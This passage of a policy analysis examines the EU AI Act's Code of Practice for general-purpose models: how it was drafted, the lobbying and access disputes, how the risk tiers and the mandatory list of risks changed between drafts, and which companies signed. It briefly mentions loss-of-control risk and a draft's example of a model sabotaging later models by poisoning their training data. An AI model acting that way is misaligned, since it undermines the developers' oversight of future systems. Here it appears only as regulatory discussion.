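The company applies its Framework to a particular model in a second document, the *Model Report*. Under Measure 7.2, the company must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to proceed. Alder might write that its conclusion depends on the filters working, and would no longer hold if a reliable method for bypassing them became public. This statement binds Alder to some extent, because if that happens, Measure 7.6 requires it to update the report and repeat the assessment.

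The company must give the AI Office an unredacted Framework, and it may redact the Model Report only where national security laws require it. The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it immediately sends an interim version with the justification (Measure 7.7). The AI Office may therefore receive the reasons for a release on the day of the release and the detailed test results three weeks later.

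The public is entitled to much less. Under Measure 10.2, a company publishes summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and it may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. CSET criticises this as a significant limit on public scrutiny, which seems right. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen would be dangerous to publish, but the level at which a tier begins rarely is. A published summary of a Model Report needs to include only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, so someone who read both companies' summaries might never learn that Alder drew its line at 50% and Birch at 60%.

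The AI Office can see both numbers, but real Frameworks are much harder to compare than those of Alder and Birch, which use the same exercises. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks. Providers' evaluations are difficult to compare because their methods, baselines and formats differ.

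In the opinion piece *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) adds that a safety assessment involves choices as well as findings, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. She argues that companies do not have to disclose these as choices, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible without dictating how companies should decide. Her claim about disclosure is somewhat too broad for signatories, who must justify their acceptance criteria and keep a record of key decisions that the AI Office can request. The claim is more accurate for the tests themselves. A company must describe how it conducted and scored them, but an official who reads that a model solved 38% of the exercises will not necessarily learn which other exercises the company considered and rejected.

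## Who drafted the Code in 2024–2025, and who was heard?

Alder and Birch can set their limits at different scores because the nine people who wrote the Safety and Security chapter left that choice to the companies. All nine were outside experts whom the AI Office had picked from a pool of volunteers. About a thousand participants could comment on their drafts. Developers of general-purpose models could also meet the drafters in separate workshops, and much of the later dispute about fairness stems from those workshops.

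### The call for participants

The AI Office opened the process on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act came into force, and gave applicants until 25 August. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) set different conditions for different applicants:

- Model providers had to show that they operated in the EU or had taken genuine steps towards doing so.
- Companies that build on other companies' models, and industry associations, also had to show a legitimate interest in the Code.
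- Civil-society and rightsholder organisations needed a presence in the EU and a legitimate interest, and had to represent a wider group that the Code would affect.
- Academics, independent experts and expert organisations had to prove relevant expertise, but could come from anywhere.

A publisher that represented only itself therefore had to look for an umbrella body, while a model provider could apply in its own name. The call described providers as the "main addressees" of the Code, which fits the supporting role that Article 56 gives everyone else. But under the same article, as reproduced in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, the AI Office and the AI Board must also aim for codes that take due account of all interested parties, including the people affected.

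Alongside the call, the AI Office ran a public consultation. According to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the office had received almost 430 replies by the first online meeting, on 30 September 2024, which nearly 1,000 people attended.

Counts of the participants vary. Gil Gasiola's *Delayed, Yet Full of Promise* (2025) reports more than 1,400 stakeholders, while Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports nearly 400 approved organisations. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, carried out its investigation with the German group LobbyControl. The numbers are compatible if the larger ones include individual academics and observers. None of these sources breaks the total down by type of participant, so "a thousand stakeholders" fairly describes the size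 of the process but is a poor guide to its balance.

### Who held the pen

The participants formed a plenary with four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three covered what became the Safety and Security chapter: assessing systemic risks, technical safeguards, and governance inside the companies. Participants could join as many groups as they liked, and all meetings were online.

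The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, with one or two chairs and two vice-chairs for each group. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl as vice-chairs. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, with Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar. Marietje Schaake chaired the group on governance, with Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung. Euronews (2024) highlighted the appointments of Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament.

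The AI Office chose the thirteen for their expertise, their ability to run such a process and their independence. Candidates could not have any financial or other interest that could affect their objectivity, and had to declare any interests connected with the Code. The role was unpaid, although it involved weekly commitments and periods of intensive work.

The chairs had a lot of authority over the text. Their task was to write a draft from the submissions, then revise it using the comments they received. Under the call, participants were to look for common ground, but it did not provide for a vote, so the chairs had to decide when, for example, a publisher and a model developer wanted opposite things. Only providers were given the opportunity to state, at a closing plenary, whether they expected to use the Code.

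The AI Office organised meetings, decided who was eligible and appointed the drafters. Under the call, the working group on risk assessment was to develop its list of systemic risks from a proposal by the AI Office. The Office, as the future supervisor, therefore influenced the subject matter from the beginning, even though it did not write the chapter.

National governments followed the work through the AI Board. The chairs presented their first draft to experts from the 27 member states on 27 November 2024 and outlined their progress to the full Board on 10 December. They met a working group of the European Parliament the next day, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The AI Office also invited public bodies from other parts of the world as observers.

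### Three drafts and a final text

The chairs started in October 2024 and published a first draft on 14 November. They admitted they had lacked time to develop detailed proposals and included open questions instead. The European Commission said the draft drew on the public consultation and a workshop with model providers on 23 October. Providers had therefore discussed the Code with the chairs before a draft existed, whereas most other participants had answered a questionnaire and attended the opening meeting.

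Participants could comment on each draft in working-group meetings and in writing.

| Draft | Published | Written comments due | Days to comment | General comments received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 | 354 |
| Second | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 | about 229 |
| Third | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 | about 158 |

The AI Office always allowed at least the two weeks for written comments that the call had promised, though two or three weeks may not have been enough. The 27 days for the second draft included Christmas and New Year. Two of the five meetings on that draft, those on governance and copyright, took place on 16 and 17 January. The deadline for written comments had already passed, so participants could not include anything they learnt there.

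The numbers for the second and third drafts come from a document request that the researcher Mateus Carvalho made through the website AsktheEU. They suggest that participation fell by more than half, but the AI Office used separate forms for individual working groups in the later rounds, so the rounds are not directly comparable. A better comparison is the form for the risk assessment group, which received about 150 contributions on the second draft and 107 on the third, a drop of 29%. Some participants may have run out of time or lost hope, and others may have been satisfied with the changes.

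The third draft was due in the week of 17 February and appeared about three weeks late. The European Commission's announcement, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), still scheduled the final text for May. The Act's deadline was 2 May, but the chairs delivered the Code on 10 July, ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties began to apply. The three comment periods had lasted 60 days in total. After the last comments, the chairs worked on the final text for more than three months without publishing another draft.

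### Workshops for providers only

The AI Office publicly disclosed the separate workshops. In its call, it announced that providers would meet the chairs in every drafting round, as well as taking part in the plenary. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed the fourth round of workshops for the week of 24 March 2025. The Commission justified the workshops by pointing out that the Code is addressed mainly to providers.

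Corporate Europe Observatory published an investigation in April 2025, based on interviews with participants, some of them anonymous, and an analysis of lobbying papers. It reports that fifteen US companies were invited to the workshops, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. They made up nearly half of the organisations invited, which implies a total of a little over thirty. European developers such as Mistral AI were also invited. The other 350 or so organisations had no access to them.

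For those organisations, the main meetings offered little room for discussion. Participants submitted questions in advance on the polling platform Slido and voted for them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. The interviewees said it sometimes avoided controversial questions. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human-rights organisation, described a meeting without a chat function, where participants could only react to other speakers with emojis. Some people had to apply for a speaking slot before seeing the document they wanted to speak about.

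Participants also had trouble finding each other. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of participants and did not get one. She wrote down the names she saw on her screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies.

In *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, an article by the journalist Cynthia Kroet (2025), the Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunities through the same channels. This is hard to reconcile with the AI Office's own call, which gave providers a channel that nobody else had. The Commission had earlier given a much better justification, which was that providers would have to carry out the Code and knew things about testing and releasing models that the drafters needed to know.

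Even Corporate Europe Observatory quotes a participant who saw the design as a possible compromise. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain pointed out that the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society, but that the Office had done so anyway and had also given the providers direct access.

That defence depends on whether other participants could find out what the providers had told the chairs. The AI Office had promised to draw up minutes and share them with the whole plenary, and the Commission repeated the promise in December 2024. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, the participants never received them. Some minutes did exist, since the documents Carvalho requested in early 2026, after the Commission had described its holdings to him, included minutes of five workshops. His list does not identify the workshops, so they may not have been the ones with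 providers.

Carvalho had to use the EU's freedom-of-information rules to try to learn who had taken part in a process described as "inclusive and transparent". The Commission took about two months to give him a substantive reply, which asked him to limit his request to 15 documents. It later sent him several batches of files.

Civil society got a workshop of its own only after the third draft. Van der Geest recalled the organisers telling participants that only minor changes were still possible. This seems the most serious complaint about procedure, because the AI Office could easily have held such a workshop in the autumn, when the chairs were still deciding on the structure.

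Google complained of the opposite imbalance, telling the Commission in a January 2025 meeting that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. This was true in the plenary, where thirty-odd providers made up less than a tenth of the nearly 400 organisations. But providers didn't have to compete with other stakeholders in the workshops. Large companies could also assign more staff to the process, while many civil-society organisations relied on one or two people to follow everything.

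Reporters Without Borders, which had warned about deepfakes, propaganda and inaccurate output from language models, left the process. Others considered leaving but feared the Code would be weaker without them. The European Writers' Council stayed and complained privately to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, about a "rushed procedure". Its web statement, *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), described the procedures as flawed and favourable to the AI industry.

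### The contractors and the Ombudsman

The AI Office also hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Officially, they helped with logistics and administration, including consolidating comments. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources say the contractors also collected questions for meetings and reviewed or summarised written submissions. Reviewing or summarising submissions is more sensitive than logistics, because a chair with 354 submissions on one draft and a few weeks to write the next would probably rely on summaries at least some of the time.

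All three contractors had links to companies that the Code would cover. Microsoft selected Wavestone in 2023 to help introduce its AI assistant Copilot in French companies and gave it a partner award in late 2024, when Wavestone was already working for the AI Office. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which described itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. CEPS's corporate members, which pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

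Such links do not prove that anyone slanted a summary, and the investigation does not identify a submission that a contractor distorted. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom Corporate Europe Observatory consulted, thought the links were not automatically a conflict of interest but were potentially problematic politically or democratically. He thought it important to know whether the contractors had declared them and whether the Commission had checked. Wavestone declined to explain its tasks, citing its customers' privacy, and the other two contractors did not answer.

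The two campaign groups then turned to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about poor administration in the EU institutions. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that they had first raised their concerns with the Commission and, by their account, got no answer. They argued that the Commission should have rejected bidders with a commercial interest in the rules. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the tender excluded conflicting interests that could harm the work, and that the Ombudsman had warned in a 2020 case against giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned. No decision on the June 2025 complaint appears to be public.

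### Pressure from companies and governments

Outside the workshops, Google and Microsoft also sent confidential papers to member states, whose representatives on the AI Board would later help assess the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory, which saw these papers, found that both companies used identical wording to ask for large-scale illegal discrimination to be moved from the mandatory list of risks to the optional one. The third draft made that change.

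The sequence is suggestive, and the identical wording shows that the two competitors coordinated, but neither shows why the drafters agreed. They may have given in, or they may have accepted the legal argument that discrimination is not a systemic risk under the Act. The Act defines systemic risks as specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker models can also discriminate.

A group of current and former MEPs saw no legal need for such changes. In a March 2025 letter to Virkkunen, they called it "dangerous, undemocratic" for the drafts to reinterpret and narrow a law that Parliament and the member states had agreed, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). Their objection went beyond the choice of risks, because if a code can narrow the meaning of an act, people without an electoral mandate can undo part of what the legislature decided.

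The companies' strongest argument was that they could refuse to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist announced that Meta would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. One anonymous civil-society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the providers' signatures, so the authorities wanted to offer them enough to make them sign. This incentive would have existed even if every meeting had been open to everyone, because any voluntary code gives the companies it addresses some power over its content.

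At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance attacked European AI regulation. In April, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the Code, and the Commission confirmed receiving the letter. The Mission called the Code too burdensome and urged the EU to pause implementation of the Act, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Corporate Europe Observatory. In early July, the heads of several large European companies called for a two-year delay to the Act and the Code.

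The Commission was receptive to some of this. After criticism from Meta and Google, Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) says that the Commission gave a few leading US companies privileged access in the last phase of drafting. If this is right, that access matters more than the workshops, because other participants had already sent their last comments and could not respond. The law article *Regulating AI Agents* also concludes that industry participation significantly shaped the Code, but it cites Nemitz and Oueslati, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

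### A favourable verdict and its limits

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies helped to found, reports in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* that it contributed to all four working groups and that most of its recommendations appear in the final text. It also welcomed the final text's wider range of risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation predates the final version, so its criticism of the Code's content applies to the third draft.

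The two MEPs who led Parliament's working group on the Act, Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, also welcomed the final Code. They acknowledged the lobbying and the geopolitical pressure but thought the Code struck a balance between industry and civil society, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

*The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), from the British think tank Chatham House, gives the most favourable assessment of the process. It praises a "transparent, inclusive process" and regards it as a model for making decisions about AI democratically. The article mentions the accusations of privileged access, as well as complaints that the speed and the technical knowledge required kept people out, but it doesn't investigate either. It also recommends that the AI Office publish a report on the lessons of the process,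 including more or less the critics' questions about which meetings should be open and how to deal with lobbying by some of the world's most powerful companies.

Calling the drafting process "inclusive" is defensible. The AI Office admitted hundreds of organisations that the Act did not require it to admit, and the chairs took written comments from all of them three times. Few technical standards get that much outside scrutiny.

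The claim that the process was "transparent" is half right. The timetable was public and anyone could read and compare the three drafts, but the conversations between the chairs and the companies were much harder to follow, and so was the drafting after March 2025. "Democratic" is the weakest of the three claims, because the AI Office appointed the drafters, the participants had no vote, and Parliament could only listen and write letters.

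Critics have shown that access was unequal, and official documents confirm their central point, but there is no proof from them that unequal access led to the rule that matters most here, which lets each company define its own risk tiers. The lobbying that Corporate Europe Observatory describes was about copyright and the list of risks. One of its sources, who works on AI governance, had seen industry resist external evaluation and risk mitigation, but thought this was nothing compared with the fight over copyright.

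The chairs were also considering capability levels early on. The principles in their first draft give the example of a rule that a model with a certain capability must have certain safeguards. The draft left open who would choose the capability, but it came before Google and Microsoft could have lobbied against the second draft. The companies may have influenced the choice of this approach at the October workshop, or they may not have needed to.

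### What the drafters asked for at the end

The nine people who drafted the Safety and Security chapter published a closing statement alongside the final text on 10 July 2025. In the statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They also wrote that it had required "difficult trade-offs" and that they had faced challenging legal constraints, but didn't say which trade-offs they had made or for whose benefit. They mentioned feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, but didn't respond to the dispute over access.

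The drafters were much more specific about the number of companies they had in mind. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the chapter, and had repeatedly told the AI Office so. The compute threshold might have singled out the most advanced models when the Act passed, but the drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. They urged the Commission to

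- raise or otherwise update the threshold;
- give providers a quick and reliable way to argue that a model above it does not belong there;
- consider thresholds that do not depend on computation alone, including ones based on capabilities;
- state publicly that it would enforce the duties only for risks at the frontier.

The assumption helps explain why the chapter requires so much explanation from companies and sets so few numbers. Officials can read ten companies' Frameworks closely and question each company about its reasons, but with fifty they would probably want a common scale. This is an inference, since the drafters did not cite the small number of companies as their reason for leaving the tiers open.

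The drafters also asked the Commission to present a mechanism for updating the chapter together with the Code. They wanted regular reviews, for example every two years, so that companies could plan ahead. Independent experts and other stakeholders should take part, though not necessarily in a process as thorough as the first. In very rare cases, emergency updates should take effect immediately, and between reviews the AI Office should issue guidance. The drafters also recommended a reporting channel for whistleblowers, and a unit within the AI Office to follow technical developments, because the office's staff were too busy with urgent deadlines to do so.

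Regular reviews would matter a great deal for the risk tiers because they could replace a company's own number with a common one once the evidence was good enough. But someone would have to reconvene the drafters or appoint new ones. An MEP who believed the Act and the Code conflicted over data on energy consumption asked the Commission to correct the problem. According to the European Ombudsman, to whom the MEP then complained, the Commission replied that it could only judge whether the Code as a whole was adequate, not amend it.

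The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*, 2026). She closed it in October and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy consumption data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

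## How did the rules on tiers and the list of risks change between drafts?

The chairs rewrote the Code repeatedly before July 2025. They dropped the requirement that a company name a level of risk it considers unacceptable, and they removed large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory must assess. The Commission says it cannot amend the finished Code.

In the second and third drafts, the chairs included short notes explaining many of their changes. The final text has no such notes, and the chairs' closing statement doesn't discuss individual measures, so readers mostly have to infer the reasons for changes made after the third draft of March 2025.

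The table compares the European Commission's first draft of November 2024 with its *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and the final chapter. Numbers in brackets refer to measures and appendices.

| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How companies define tiers | By "severity", sorting capabilities, tendencies and other sources of risk (9.3) | By capabilities, scenarios, expected harm, type of use or a mix, if possible on a "comparable scale" (4.2) | In measurable terms: capabilities, tendencies, outcomes, scenarios, expected harm, risk estimates or a mix (II.1.2) | In measurable terms and always by capabilities; other metrics are optional extras (4.1) |
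| Must they name a tier of unacceptable risk? | Yes, one that is "intolerable" without safeguards (9.3) | Yes, for every identified risk (4.2) | Yes, for at least the four listed risks (II.1.2) | No, only a tier the model has not reached (4.1) |
| Risks every signatory must assess | Six (6.1) | Five (3.2) | Four (Appendix 1.1) | Four (Appendix 1.4), plus any others the company identifies (2.1) |
| Outside evaluators before release | "Sufficient" independent testing (17.1) | Only in specified cases (16.1) | For every identified risk from November 2025, with exceptions (II.11.1) | For every identified risk, with exceptions (Appendix 3.5) |

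### The tier that companies no longer have to name

The chairs had not yet decided what the tiers would look like when they wrote the first draft. They asked participants whether a standard or consensus was forming, and whether "severity" was the right word, since risk combines severity with probability.

The second draft came closest to a common limit. Companies would still have chosen their own tiers, but where possible on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". They would also have followed any guidance from the AI Office, including on what level of risk was unacceptable. The AI Office could therefore have told Alder and Birch to use the same hacking exercises and which level to treat as unacceptable. But the draft did not require it to write such guidance, so the companies might still have chosen their own limits.

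The chairs removed the common scale from the third draft, saying it "contradicted the flexibility" companies had to define tiers in different ways. The two provisions did conflict, but the chairs could also have resolved this by reducing the flexibility, and they didn't explain why they preferred to keep it. They also stopped requiring tiers for risks outside the mandatory list, citing feedback that tiers might not suit all of them. AI Office guidance remained in the draft, but only as an alternative to best practices endorsed by international bodies. Neither appears in Measure 4.1 of the final chapter.

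The European Commission's third draft also gave two examples of an unacceptable tier. In the first, a model could fully automate cyber-attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no greater cost than human experts. A company would need very strong protection against theft of the model before reaching that tier, and the chairs noted that such protection did not exist yet. In the second, a model sabotages later models by poisoning their training data, and no model should reach that tier at all.

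A company could therefore have released a model in an "unacceptable" tier like the first one if its safeguards reduced the risk enough. Alder's 50% line would probably have counted as one of these tiers. The final text has a similar effect for Alder, because it must outline the safeguards it would need at 50%.

But besides the label, the third draft required a company to explain how each tier related to a harmful outcome, and to describe in its Framework the conditions under which it would not proceed because its safeguards were insufficient. The final Code does not require the "unacceptable risk tier" that some accounts mention, which comes from a draft. A company can comply with the final Code without ever writing down a level of ability that it would refuse to reach.

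The chairs gave no public reason for this change, so the following explanations are guesses. The legal constraints they mentioned in their closing statement may have contributed, since Article 56 does not require a code to set levels of risk. Companies may also have objected to stopping points that the public could recognise.

There is better evidence for why the final text requires companies to define every tier by capability. In March 2025, the chairs required companies to forecast future tiers only for dangerous capabilities, because stakeholders had said that outcomes such as widespread economic damage were harder to predict. The chairs probably applied the same reasoning to the tiers themselves. The final requirement rules out a tier defined only by a statement such as "a 1% chance of a billion euros in damage", which the third draft allowed.

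The final text requires a company's measures to be state of the art instead of setting a common scale. The preamble to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) allows an exception where a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

### Looser, then stricter rules for outside evaluators

After the first draft, some respondents asked the chairs for stricter requirements on outside evaluators, while others wanted the whole commitment to be voluntary. Providers argued that the field was too young and feared "a de facto pre-approval regime", in which they could not release a model without an outsider's consent.

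In the European Commission's second draft, the chairs responded by limiting the requirement to specified cases. A company that could not find a qualified assessor could rely on its own assessment if it justified this in the Model Report. It could also reject an assessor's conclusions if it recorded the disagreement.

The third draft made outside assessment the normal rule for every identified risk. It exempted models derived from a safe model or at least as safe as one already on the market, and companies that searched and found no qualified assessor. To meet the providers' concerns, the chairs postponed the rule until 2 November 2025 and let companies turn down assessors who would not protect trade secrets. They also made clear that the AI Office would not necessarily have a role before release. The chairs explained these concessions more clearly than their decision to make outside assessment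 the normal rule.

The final text keeps that rule without the postponement, but narrows the outsiders' task from "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations" in the third draft to model evaluations alone. The first two drafts had also suggested that outsiders might review a company's Framework, including its tiers, but Appendix 3.5 contains no such suggestion. The reason for the narrower task isn't on record either.

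### How the list of mandatory risks shrank

The first draft listed six risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; the automated use of models for AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The list later shrank to four, but only discrimination disappeared entirely. In the second draft, the chairs merged automated AI research into loss of control, which they briefly renamed "loss of human oversight" before respondents persuaded them that the old name was clearer.

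Manipulation stayed on the list, but its emphasis changed. The first draft's entry included disinformation, election interference and loss of trust in the media. By March 2025, it covered distorting people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm on a large scale, and its examples were large-scale fraud, exploiting people based on protected characteristics and manipulating high-stakes decision-makers. By then, "Risk to democratic processes" had moved to a secondary list with privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression. The final text widened the manipulation entry again to cover the beliefs of large populations as well as their behaviour.

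The chairs said they shortened the list to concentrate on risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. They also said that other laws, including the Act's own rules on AI systems and the General Data Protection Regulation, dealt better with some of the other risks. They emphasised that they still considered those risks serious.

The first reason has some basis in the Act. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by what a model *can* do, whereas the second draft traced illegal discrimination to "model propensities", or what a model *tends* to do. Lobbying by Google and Microsoft may also have influenced the chairs, but this is an inference.

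In a note in the second draft, the AI Office suggested that the list of systemic risks might be better placed in its own guidelines, because the concept of systemic risk had to mean the same for every provider, including those that did not sign the Code. A public authority would then have decided which risks every provider had to consider. The list stayed in the Code, and the chairs' notes on the third draft don't explain why.

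Some critics thought the remaining list was still too long. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, commented on the third draft in *EU AI Act*. It objected that the draft would "enshrine two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk". It also criticised the reduced transparency requirements but welcomed the measure on acceptance criteria.

### The parliamentarians' letter

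The March 2025 letter to Commissioner Virkkunen had eight signatories. Seven, including Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and Svenja Hahn, were current or former members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. The eighth was Carme Artigas, a former Spanish minister who had led the negotiations for the member states. The signatories had represented both Parliament and the member states and came from several political groups, so they were well placed to say what the negotiators had intended.

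They complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had suddenly become entirely voluntary. For example, they warned that providers of the most influential models could adopt extreme political positions or help foreign powers interfere in elections. They asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary.

The wording of the third draft only partly supports the complaint. Measure II.3.1 imposed a duty, stating that a company "shall additionally select" any other systemic risk that it can reasonably foresee and that is specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But the heading of the secondary list described the risks as "for potential consideration", and the chairs wrote in their notes of risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate". A company could have cited either phrase to argue that assessing these risks was optional.

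The first two drafts were no stricter than the third about risks outside the mandatory list. Under the first draft, companies "may identify further systemic risks". In the second, the chairs invited companies to draw on a list of additional risks, though another passage committed them to considering it. The third draft was therefore firmer on privacy than the first two, but it dropped discrimination and the explicit references to elections.

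The signatories also made a more ambitious legal argument, that the chairs had confused which models the rules cover with which risks providers must assess. In their view, a model's capabilities could determine whether the rules covered it, but the provider of a covered model would have to assess all the risks it posed to health, safety, fundamental rights and society. They compared this with the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess their effects on fundamental rights.

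Article 3(65) weakens this argument. It includes negative effects on fundamental rights, as the signatories said, but it also requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. That condition comes from the Act, not the chairs. A slanted chatbot that influences an election is a risk to democracy, and its reach could make its impact significant under the definition. But much weaker models can be slanted too, so the risk may not be specific to high-impact capabilities.

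The signatories could reply by citing Recital 110, which says that systemic risks may include harmful bias and discrimination. The legislator evidently did not think that the capability condition excluded them in principle. A recital cannot remove a condition from an article, but it can influence how strictly the Commission or a court reads that condition. One could argue, for instance, that employers entrust thousands of hiring decisions to a model only because it is so capable.

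The Act permits a short mandatory list of systemic risks as long as providers also have to look for other risks that qualify. Article 55 obliges providers to assess "possible systemic risks at Union level" and contains no closed list, so a code that let them ignore a risk meeting the definition would fall short of the Act. Under Article 56, a code is to identify the type and nature of systemic risks, which allows its drafters to single out some for special treatment.

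The final text takes roughly this position, keeping the four risks and requiring every company to search for others. The search starts from the five types of harm in Article 3(65), which include harm to fundamental rights. The third draft's secondary list had covered much the same harms, so the main change is that the search is now clearly part of every company's assessment.

Suppose Alder's model ranks job applicants from one ethnic group lower than equally qualified others. Under the second draft, Alder would have had to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk and name an unacceptable tier for it. Under the final text, Alder has to consider discrimination as a possible systemic risk, but it may conclude that the problem is not specific to advanced capabilities and assess it no further. Otherwise, Alder has to assess the risk fully, though it may use criteria other than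 tiers.

The parliamentarians thus got a compulsory search for risks to fundamental rights, but the company still judges first whether it has found one. Their letter probably contributed to the clearer wording, since it came during the last round of comments and addressed this point, though the chairs did not confirm its influence.

### The opposite objection

A few weeks after the letter, the legal scholar Martin Ebers argued in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025) that the third draft demanded too much. He cited the Court of Justice's rule that an implementing act, a Commission measure for applying a law, may neither amend nor supplement that law, and concluded that the chairs could not add obligations to the Act. The parliamentarians had cited a related rule of the Court, that the legislature must decide the essential elements of a law itself, and concluded that the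 chairs could not remove obligations.

His main example from the safety rules was outside assessment. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models and carry out adversarial testing, but does not require them to hire independent assessors. His other examples were copyright measures, such as one on checking how others had collected protected content. He did not object to the risk tiers.

Ebers is right that the Act doesn't oblige companies to use outside assessors. But Article 55 requires evaluations "reflecting the state of the art" and leaves open who must perform them. Recital 114, which Ebers cites in his favour, mentions independent external testing as one way to test a model, where appropriate. Article 56 also provides for a code to set out measures and procedures for assessing systemic risks, and a code that could only repeat Article 55 would have little purpose. A rule that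 calls for outside evaluators when a model may be more dangerous than its predecessors seems a reasonable way to specify the evaluation duty in Article 55, and it is easier to defend because it excuses companies that can't find any.

He overstated his constitutional argument, which depends on the Code's legal status. He wrote that the Code would take effect only if the Commission approved it through an implementing act, and that it would then create a presumption of conformity. Under Article 56 as it stood at the time, the Commission could approve a code this way, but providers could rely on one without such approval. Only harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity. A company that considers outside evaluators excessive may also decline to sign the Code.

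Ebers anticipated this reply and expected the Code to shape how the Commission interprets and enforces the Act, whatever the Code's formal status. His concern is fair, because a company that doesn't sign still has to persuade an authority that has probably learned from the Code what good compliance looks like.

The chairs had already cut requirements for similar reasons before Ebers wrote. In the European Commission's third draft, they reduced the duty to publish Frameworks and Model Reports "to better align with the AI Act", and they removed a documentation measure because the Act did not require it. These cuts make it more plausible that legal caution also led them to drop the unacceptable tier. Ebers's argument would have applied even more strongly to a common limit on risk than to outside evaluators, since Article 55 at least requires evaluations, whereas the Act sets no level of acceptable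 risk for a code to spell out.

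## What tiers have the signatories set?

The drafters set no common limit, so the only limits under the Code are those that companies have written for themselves. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories. Six were large American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM), and two were the European developers Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. The other thirteen were Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Domyn, Fastweb, Almawave, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

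*Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (Euronews, 2025) reported 26 first signatories on 1 August 2025. The Commission's page now lists 21 and gives no reason for the difference. It also doesn't show which of the 21 have signed the Safety and Security chapter. According to the Commission's FAQ, that chapter is optional for a provider that neither develops nor intends to develop a model with systemic risk. Several of the listed signatories are small firms that may never train such a model.

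Meta is the most important company missing from the list. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that Meta would not sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only one chapter, calling the copyright rules an overreach. The large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list either.

Kaplan's complaint resembles Ebers's argument that the drafters had added obligations to the Act. Meta's refusal to sign the Code frees it from the duty to define risk tiers, but Article 55 still binds it, so it has to persuade the Commission that its own method is adequate.

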